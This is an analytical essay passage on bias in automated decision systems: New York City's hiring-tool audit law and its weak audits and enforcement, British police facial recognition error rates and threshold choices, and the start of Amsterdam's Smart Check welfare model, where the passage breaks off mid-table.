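The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool on them. None of these duties apply to the tool's developer, usually a software vendor, mainly because the city has little power over companies outside it.

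The audit requirement covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only the one that relies on it more heavily needs an audit.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each by the higher rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool produces scores rather than a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores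 above the median.

The 0.8 ratio matters because of the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. They generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence that a hiring procedure works against that group if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women in the example are exactly at 0.8, and one fewer success would put them below it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal body that handles job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A procedure with a ratio above 0.8 can still be unlawful, and an employer can sometimes justify one with a lower ratio.

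Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. It might well be breaking others, but in the city the Commission on Human Rights handles those, while the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. For the department, the question has changed from whether a tool discriminates to whether a company has posted the right document, which resembles what Rein called secondary reframing. In 2023, news outlets described the law as making companies prove that their software was not sexist or racist, and anyone who believed them would naturally have taken a published audit as proof of that.

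### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engine results. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were available only to people who had saved them. The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team released its data and code so that others could check the results.

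Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group. The other 59% had no clear pattern, so the low ratios don't show a uniform preference for White applicants.

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), examined 13 reports from the law's first months and found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. That can be consistent with Gerchick and colleagues' 53%, which counts audits with at least one low ratio, not the low ratios themselves. The earlier study's reports had about 30 ratios each on average, and the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine of the 13 reports. A vendor and a critic can therefore both be right when the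 vendor says almost all the ratios are at least 0.8 and the critic says most audits include a lower one. With so many comparisons, some low ratios will also turn up by chance, especially in small groups.

Gerchick and colleagues found worse problems in how auditors produced the figures. The rules allow an auditor to use invented or specially collected "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. In one such audit, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit a company posts on its website may include little or none of its own hiring data.

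Comparing scores with the median is another weakness. An employer may interview only the top tenth of applicants, and two groups equally likely to score above the median could have very different chances of reaching the top tenth. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let an auditor exclude certain periods from the data, provided the employer discloses this, and test either the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

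### Applicants who left the question blank

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. The law requires employers to report how many people the auditor left out for this reason, but the published ratio covers only the others. How much this matters depends on who was left out. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, and that another 40 people, 4 of whom advance, did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.84, but if all 40 were women, including them would lower it to 0.66.

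| Who the 40 people are | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84, for women |
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 46 of 140 (33%) | 0.66, for women |
| 20 women and 20 men, 2 of each advancing | 52 of 120 (43%) | 44 of 120 (37%) | 0.85, for women |
| All men | 54 of 140 (39%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.92, for men |

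The published ratio of 0.84 would reassure most employers, but if the missing applicants were all women, the true figure would be about 0.66, well below the four-fifths line. If they were all men, women would be the favoured group, and if they were an even mixture, the ratio would hardly change.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to it, and that either none or all of them had advanced. On the less favourable assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that such extremes are unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants were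 included, so they don't estimate how many tools disadvantage a group.

Auditors could narrow the range with little effort by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, though the law does not require this. The table's figures depend on knowing that 4 of the 40 did. Without that number, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's 50% could be anything from 0.60 to 1.17.

### Eightfold's pass

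Eightfold AI sells software that compares candidates with a job's requirements and gives each a match score of up to five stars. In 2026 it published an audit by the auditing firm BABL AI under the words "We passed." According to Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), the male ratio was 0.96, and no racial group had a ratio below 0.93. The lowest ratio for any combination of race and sex was 0.88, for Asian women.

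The law sets no pass mark, so the criteria for the pass came from elsewhere. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets out the method BABL AI uses, bases its criteria on the text of the law and its creators' experience of testing systems. This is not improper, and the paper warns that purely mathematical tests are not enough to capture bias. But Gerchick and colleagues mention an auditor that passed tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

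Eightfold's data have the same gap. The comparison of men and women covers 23.8 million assessments, about a quarter of the total, and leaves out 75 million because the candidate's sex was unknown. The racial comparison covers 15.4 million, or 15%, and leaves out 85.6 million. Eightfold ran the tests itself in January 2026, and BABL AI then audited them. Eightfold counted candidates who scored at or above the median, whereas Gerchick and colleagues describe the city's rule as counting only those above it. Scores go up in half stars, so many candidates may share the median score, and counting them could change the published ratios.

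Eightfold nevertheless has a good case. It published the number of missing records next to the results and stated that the audit does not certify the model as "bias-free". Candidates choose whether to give their sex and race, and the city's rules forbid auditors to guess them from names. The candidates of unknown sex would also have to score very differently from the rest to bring the male ratio down to 0.8. Suppose that they divide into men and women in the same proportions as the other candidates, and that the women among them score like other women. For the ratio to fall to 0.8, only 47% of the men among them could score at or above the median, against 63% of the women. That gap of 16 percentage points compares with about 2 among candidates who stated their sex. It is possible, but nothing in the audit suggests it.

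An employer can't use the audit to determine whether its own cut-off is fair, and Eightfold doesn't claim otherwise. The audit also doesn't compare the software with human recruiters, whom no law requires anyone to audit, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.88 and asks for a person to decide instead may be choosing the worse option.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 New York employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Consumer Reports, a consumer group that helped with the study, concludes in *New Research* that laws of this kind can create a lot of work for consumers, who probably won't do it when it is hard.

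Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other employers' missing audits break the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer may have no automated hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may be waiting for an auditor. It may have emailed its notices, put its audit somewhere hard to find, or decided to keep a completed audit private. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

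Publishing an audit can also be risky. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a discrimination suit, which can cost an employer far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

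Hiding audit results is poor evidence of a conflict between frames. An employer that hides an impact ratio of 0.7 on its lawyer's advice sees the figure much as a civil rights lawyer would, as possible evidence of discrimination. The two differ in what they stand to gain or lose if a judge sees it.

The argument over who should have to publish began before the law took effect. Groves and colleagues, some of whom were among the campaigners and researchers who had commented, read the 46 public comments on the city's last draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms called the draft too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted to let companies use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Auditing firms defended independent audits. Civil society groups wanted to delete the words "substantially assist" because an employer could escape the law by saying that its staff made the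 real decisions. The city kept the words, as industry wanted.

Each party's position matched its interests so closely that frames add little to the explanation, but the parties also disagree on principle. The industry's version of the rule covers hiring decisions, so it depends on how far the employer relied on the score, while the critics' version covers any scoring of applicants, whatever the employer does with the result. Wright and colleagues favour the critics' approach because, under the present rule, two companies may score an applicant with the same software, but only one of them may have to publish an audit.

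### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller, in a December 2025 audit covering the law's first two years, called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

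Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm could gain business from stricter enforcement.

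The Comptroller and the department applied the same legal requirements to the same companies, and neither asked whether the requirements made sense. The simplest explanation for their different findings is that the department checked less carefully. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department largely conceded this when it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, including better reviews of bias audits.

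The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the ACLU, of employers that had already published audits. They were among the companies most willing to comply, or at least to be seen complying, and the comparison doesn't cover companies that had posted no audit.

In its defence, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to act mainly on complaints. Its task is also harder than the Comptroller's, because it must be able to prove a violation if an employer contests it, while an auditor only has to identify a potential one. The law does not let the department order an employer to fix or abandon a tool because of a low ratio.

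This defence is weak where it relies on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Many applicants never learn that software scored them, so they don't know to complain. Complaints would likely be few whether or not employers were obeying the law.

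The department nevertheless refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it. The refusal may reveal an action frame in which the department's job is to answer complaints, not look for violations. However, a department with too few staff would behave the same way, and only a larger budget would show which explanation is right.

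### What applicants have sued over

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants, sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a legal commentary on the case, says the suit targets a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, which appears to be the match score that had passed the bias audits. The applicants allege a breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act rather than bias. They say Eightfold secretly compiled reports on them. The act is a federal law that gives people rights over the reports that credit bureaus and similar companies sell about them, including the rights to be told about a report and to dispute it.

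In a New York Times interview quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026), Kistler said, "I deserve to know what's being collected about me and shared with employers." An impact ratio doesn't provide this information because it compares groups. A candidate in a group with a ratio of 1 can still have a low score because the software misread a job title.

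Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argues that the act does not cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The applicants say that the company also collects data from social media and other websites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). A court can settle where the information came from, because that is a question of fact. Whether Eightfold supplies software or sells reports is closer to what Schön meant by naming, because the name largely determines what the company owes the applicant. But Eightfold would have good reason to say it supplies software even if it privately saw the merits of calling its product a report.

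Derek Mobley sued Workday, another maker of hiring software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). An audit under Local Law 144 would be relevant to his race claim but not to his age or disability claims, since the law requires no figures for either.

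In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Workday under California law because the company has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, as lawyers at Duane Morris pointed out. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the Workday and Eightfold suits as tests of unsettled legal theories.

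### Where frames do make a difference

Much of the dispute over the audits is about one shared problem, which missing data and weak checking have left unresolved. If the city fixed everything researchers have found wrong with the audits, every employer would post its results in a central register, auditors would know each applicant's sex and race and use the employer's real cut-off, and officials would check the reports properly. Vendors might object to the cost, but they could accept these changes without changing their idea of what bias is. Gerchick and colleagues would have most of what they recommend. The two sides could then find out whether Eightfold's ratios really are above 0.8, and the answer would settle that point for both.

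Mobley would need more than these audits provide, because the law doesn't tell auditors to measure the age and disability bias he alleges. The city council could extend the law to cover both, and auditors could then use the same kind of calculation. Kistler's complaint involves the same score that auditors examine, but it concerns whether applicants can see their reports and correct mistakes. Her complaint would remain even if every ratio were exactly 1, and Eightfold could let all applicants do both without changing how it measures bias.

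Frames conflict when people disagree about whether unequal results amount to discrimination. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who collected no data on ethnicity or gender and believed this made bias impossible. The auditor thought they were wrong. Their belief makes some sense if bias means taking a person's race or sex into account, but very little if it means one group does worse than another.

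The federal government, whose agencies devised the four-fifths rule, is now divided over the second meaning. Mills reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcing the law against unequal results contradicts Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans discrimination at work. Even a complete and honest audit would not settle this dispute, because a civil rights lawyer would see a ratio of 0.66 as a reason to investigate a tool, while someone who agrees with the memo could accept the same figure and conclude only that men and women got different results.

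## Why did one test of police facial recognition lead to different remedies?

Much of the disagreement over New York's hiring audits came from missing data. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, largely avoided that problem when it commissioned a test of the face search that every British police force uses. A public laboratory ran the test on volunteers who had stated their age, gender and ethnicity. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, and the parties to the dispute have accepted them but still want different remedies. Police chiefs had responded to early results by raising a setting and then lowering it again. The Home Office bought a new algorithm. The privacy regulator complained that nobody had told it about the bias, and some campaigners questioned whether police should search people's faces at all.

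### From a photograph to a suspect

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's CCTV, can search the database for the same face. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. (In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist.) Forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

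The software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, scores each photograph for its similarity to the picture and returns those that score above the match threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

Suppose the right person's photograph scores 0.83 and a stranger's scores 0.81. At a threshold of 0.80 the operator sees both, at 0.82 only the right person's, and at 0.85 neither. A higher threshold can remove wrong candidates, right ones or both, depending on how well the software separates them, which is harder with a blurred picture.

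### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested police facial recognition software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' and extras' agencies and the police cadets. Some were styled like custody photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, which were split roughly equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

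The false positive identification rate, which comes from the second set of searches, is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate scoring above the threshold. It isn't the share of all matches that are wrong, because it leaves out searches for people who are in the database. It also isn't the share of people in the database whom the software wrongly picks out.

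At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. That is 4, 400 and 550 searches out of every 10,000. The table gives these counts for other thresholds. Its second column covers a separate 10,000 searches for people who are in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False match, white subjects | False match, Asian subjects | False match, Black subjects |
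|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9,190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 9,740 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 9,900 | 4 | 400 | 550 |
| 0.75 | 9,950 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 |
| 0.70 | 9,980 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 |

The averages combine very different rates within groups. At 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men. The rate was 5.3% for Asian men. For people aged 42 and over it was 0.1%, far below the rate for younger people.

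A high threshold also produces unequal results. At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found the right photograph for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

The counts are a better guide to the pattern than to what happens in a police station. Most of the volunteers' pictures were good, whereas CCTV stills are often poor. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so it is much more likely to include a stranger who looks like the person police want.

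### Who is "100 times" more likely to be misidentified?

Critics of the technology often say the test found false matches to be 100 times more likely for some people, but they don't all mean the same people. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, compared Black women with white women. The human rights organisation Liberty compared Asian faces with white ones, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Both comparisons agree with the laboratory's figures. The false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, and 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. For Black subjects overall, the rate was nearly 140 times that for white subjects.

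These ratios apply only at a threshold of 0.80. The Asian rate was about eight times the white rate at 0.75 and less than four times at 0.70. But the gap between the two groups grew from about 400 false matches per 10,000 searches at 0.80 to about 3,200 at 0.70. Anyone who judged the system by the ratio alone would wrongly conclude that lowering the threshold made it fairer.

The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the false matches came from only one or two of the 168 white volunteers. One more falsely matched volunteer could have halved the ratio. The disparity is real, since a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests, but the figure of 100 is unreliable.

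The laboratory grouped searches by the person in the search photograph, but a false match harms someone else, whose photograph is in the database. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group, though the risk also depends on whom police search for and whose photographs they keep. The figure therefore does not mean that an Asian man with a custody photograph is 100 times as likely as a white man to become a suspect by mistake. When the laboratory reweighted its searches at 0.70 to match the pattern of arrests, white men's share of the wrong top candidates rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias.

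### Why police chiefs changed the threshold twice

Police chiefs received the laboratory's early results in September 2024, more than a year before the public saw any. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and this greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents, seen by Wilding and Boffey, show that the share of searches giving a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

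Out of every 1,000 searches, 560 gave officers a possible lead under the old threshold and 140 did under the new one. Some of the 420 leads that the forces described as lost pointed to the wrong person, but the figures in the documents don't show how many. Two invented examples, both consistent with the drop from 560 to 140, show how much that number matters.

| Per 1,000 searches | Right person listed, old threshold | Only wrong people listed, old threshold | Right person listed, new threshold | Only wrong people listed, new threshold |
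|---|---|---|---|---|
| If most old matches were wrong | 150 | 410 | 138 | 2 |
| If most old matches were right | 450 | 110 | 139 | 1 |

In the first example, the higher threshold means the police lose 12 useful searches and avoid 408 useless ones, so the reversal is very hard to defend. In the second, they lose 311 useful searches, some of which would have identified violent offenders.

The laboratory's results favour the first example, because its software still found 92% of the right photographs at a threshold of 0.90. But a blurred CCTV image of the right person may score well below 0.90, which would favour the second example. Forces could find out which is closer to practice by checking, in a sample of old searches, who the person in the picture turned out to be.

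Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time, which gives officers themselves a reason to want a higher threshold. But a higher threshold also misses more of the people police are looking for, so Wilding and Boffey are only partly right to call the setting that the forces rejected "a more accurate version".

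Police chiefs knew about the bias and still chose the setting that gave more leads. The reversal is evidence of the forces' action frame, but it is not conclusive, because a chief who believed that most of the lost matches were correct could have made the same choice while caring about bias as much as any critic.

### The Home Office's three answers

The Home Office says the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". At a threshold of 0.80, those circumstances cover many searches, including those for women, Black and Asian people, and anyone under 42, whenever the person is not in the database.

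The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, but it is probably 0.80 or lower. According to the official summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person, if that person is in the database, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, it did so in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the police use 0.75, false matches occur in 24% of the relevant searches for Black subjects and 2.4% for white subjects, several times the published headline rates.

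The second answer is that people check every result. The Home Office treats a match as intelligence, never as evidence, and says the checks by operators and investigators are safeguards that "have always been in place". The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards". The laboratory tested only the software, so its results couldn't show whether the safeguards were adequate.

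His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, has since examined the checks. It reported in November 2026 that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their use of the searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the findings by a company that sells face comparison software, gives a figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% in the police chiefs' documents, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

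The inspectorate had itself encouraged the growth in searches. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search for any face they had a picture of before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update reported in *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The Home Office's third answer is new software made by Idemia. Cognitec's version 5.5 dates from 2020, and the company has since released version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A developer can reasonably object to being judged by a version several updates old, though the objection also raises the question of why the police were still using that version.

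Responsibility for the system's mistakes is divided between the Home Office, which chooses the software, and the police, who set the threshold that affects how many mistakes it makes. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, policing minister Sarah Jones (2025) described the Home Office as the system's provider and police forces as its users. She said the Home Office had commissioned the test so that forces could check whether they were meeting their equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. In March 2026, in another answer titled *Police*, Jones (2026) added that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force.

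### What the regulator and Parliament asked for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, first heard of the bias about a week before the results were published. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In *Biometrics*, a written answer for the Home Office in the House of Lords, David Hanson (2025) said officials had briefed the ICO before publication. Both accounts can be true, but according to Hanson's timeline, ministers had known since October 2024 and the Home Office had received the final report in April 2025. People outside could not question the findings until they had seen them.

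The ICO wanted to know about such risks in time to act on them, regardless of which threshold the police used. It has never treated the test as a reason to end face searches. Its August 2026 report supported responsible use of the technology, although its audits had found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

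The Home Office had said that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". In its letter of March 2026, Parliament's human rights committee asked whether police would have to use those settings or could choose others. The question mattered because the old software also had a setting, 0.85, at which the laboratory had found no statistically significant gaps in false matches, but the forces had found a higher threshold unworkable.

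The committee also asked how the Home Office keeps track of people whom police arrest because of a mistaken match, and how many there have been. In a further answer in January, headed *Police*, Jones (2026) had given no estimate of misidentifications when asked for one, and had referred to the coming inspection. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. As with complaints to New York's helpline, the absence of reports is weak evidence that there were no cases, because a wrongful arrest could easily go unreported. The person arrested may never learn that police used a face search, and if the officer doesn't log the search, there is no record of it to count.

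### People wrongly identified, and victims of crime

Liberty told the committee about alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities after mistaken face matches. In one case, which the Guardian reported in February 2026, police arrested an Asian man over a burglary 100 miles away. If the problem is discrimination, as Liberty contends, an operator's check doesn't fix it when Asian people must rely on that check far more often than white people.

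Some reported mistakes involve software other than the one the laboratory tested. Live cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He sued the Metropolitan Police. The force's live system uses a different algorithm, and POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Thompson's case shows how a mistake can affect the person identified, but it isn't evidence about searches of the national database.

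Other groups see the problem as starting with the database. Big Brother Watch's *Spike in the use of retrospective facial recognition sparks privacy concerns* (2023) objected that police had kept photographs of unconvicted people that the law requires them to delete. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, reported that many people in the database had never been charged. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate found in 2026 that forces were still keeping photographs they should have deleted. This objection about surveillance is directly connected to the error rates, because a face search can't wrongly pick out someone whose photograph has been deleted.

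Victims of crime have a strong interest in police using facial recognition. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes how Craig Walters attacked a woman after following her off a bus. South Wales Police searched for his face using CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence. The factsheet also cites a study by the same force in which identifying someone typically took minutes with face searches and about 14 days without them. The human rights committee criticised the technology in other respects but accepted that it could help uphold victims' rights.

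But victims need police to find the right suspect, so their interest is narrower than the forces' interest in leads. A woman whose attacker is still free gains nothing when officers spend a week investigating someone who resembles him. The higher threshold may have served victims well if most of the 420 lost matches were wrong, but if most were right, it badly failed victims, including any who were Black or Asian.

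### Would a better algorithm satisfy everyone?

The new software has taken longer than the Home Office expected. In December 2025 the ministry planned to trial it with police early in 2026. In March 2026 the trial, part of a £26 million national system, was still some months away. In November 2026 the Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start introducing the software in 2027. The announcement described the algorithm as "without bias" and did not mention settings.

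Suppose that, at the threshold police use, the new software finds as many of the right people as the old software did, with hardly any false matches in any group. Police forces would have their leads, the Home Office would have kept its promise, and victims would be better off. Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* records that a member of the House of Lords wanted police to stop using the algorithm "until it can be improved", and that member should be content too. Most of Liberty's complaint about unequal errors would disappear. These parties all see false matches as a problem, and their dispute over the threshold was about what to do while the software could not solve it.

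If the new software is only somewhat better, forces will still have to decide, as they did in 2024, how many wrong candidates to accept for each right one, though the trade-off will be less severe. Until the law changes, each force's chief constable will make that decision.

The ICO's complaint would apply even if the software were perfect, since a ministry can withhold a good test result as easily as a bad one. Part of the committee's complaint would also apply, because it wants someone to count mistaken arrests whatever their cause. In a letter to the committee (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had also asked for regular published data. None of these requests conflicts with what the police want from a face search, so the Home Office could grant them all without anyone changing their view of the technology.

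The government has moved some way towards this. Its plans of November 2026 would require independent tests for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government did not say in its announcement who would set the match threshold.

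Opponents of surveillance would gain least from better software. After a 2023 test of the algorithm that London and South Wales police use, the campaign group StopWatch argued that accuracy was only one issue among many. *Civil society* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that several digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office in June 2026 with the minimum legal protections they wanted, so at least some of them were prepared to discuss limits. Police could meet one of their demands by deleting the photographs they have no right to keep, which they already have a legal duty to do. Beyond that, the two sides disagree about whether the state should be able to look up almost anyone it has ever arrested from a picture of their face. An error-free search might worry the campaigners more than the present one because it would work on everybody.

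## Why did welfare claimants' representatives in Amsterdam oppose a model built to be fair?

British campaigners objected to police face searches partly because the software made far more mistakes with some groups than with others. But in Amsterdam, the committee that represented welfare claimants asked the city to drop an algorithm called Smart Check in March 2022, two months before the first test showed that the model was biased. The city had designed Smart Check to be fairer than its own staff. Over the following 18 months, it corrected the bias, tried the model on real applications, found new signs of bias and abandoned the project. The people involved largely accepted that the trial had failed, but they disagreed about what had been wrong with the project.

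### A model to reduce wrongful investigations

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may also delay money that applicants badly need. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, more than half of the city's welfare investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people".

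The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also hoped to catch mistakes before they turned into debts, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. According to one internal projection, the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials knew how badly such a project could go, because the Dutch state had recently wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a childcare benefits scandal that involved an algorithm.

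Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about an applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The version the city tested left out age, sex and nationality, and the developers tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each item has added to a score. An application that scored above 0.56 was flagged for further checks. According to the system's public entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer reviewed the flag, another investigated, and an employee from a different department made the final decision.

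The developers trained the model on the results of 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam and whose group the city consulted, warned that such a model can learn the investigators' prejudices. The records were also a poor sample of ordinary applicants. Investigators had found more than half of the cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that judging which cases were worth investigating was partly subjective.

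### An equal share of wrongful investigations

The city decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. It measured this by dividing the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the group's total size. The false positive rate divides the same number by only the number of people in the group who should not have been flagged, so the two measures can give quite different impressions. The table converts Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the first version of the model into counts per 1,000 applicants.

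| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 of 1,000 (35%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) |
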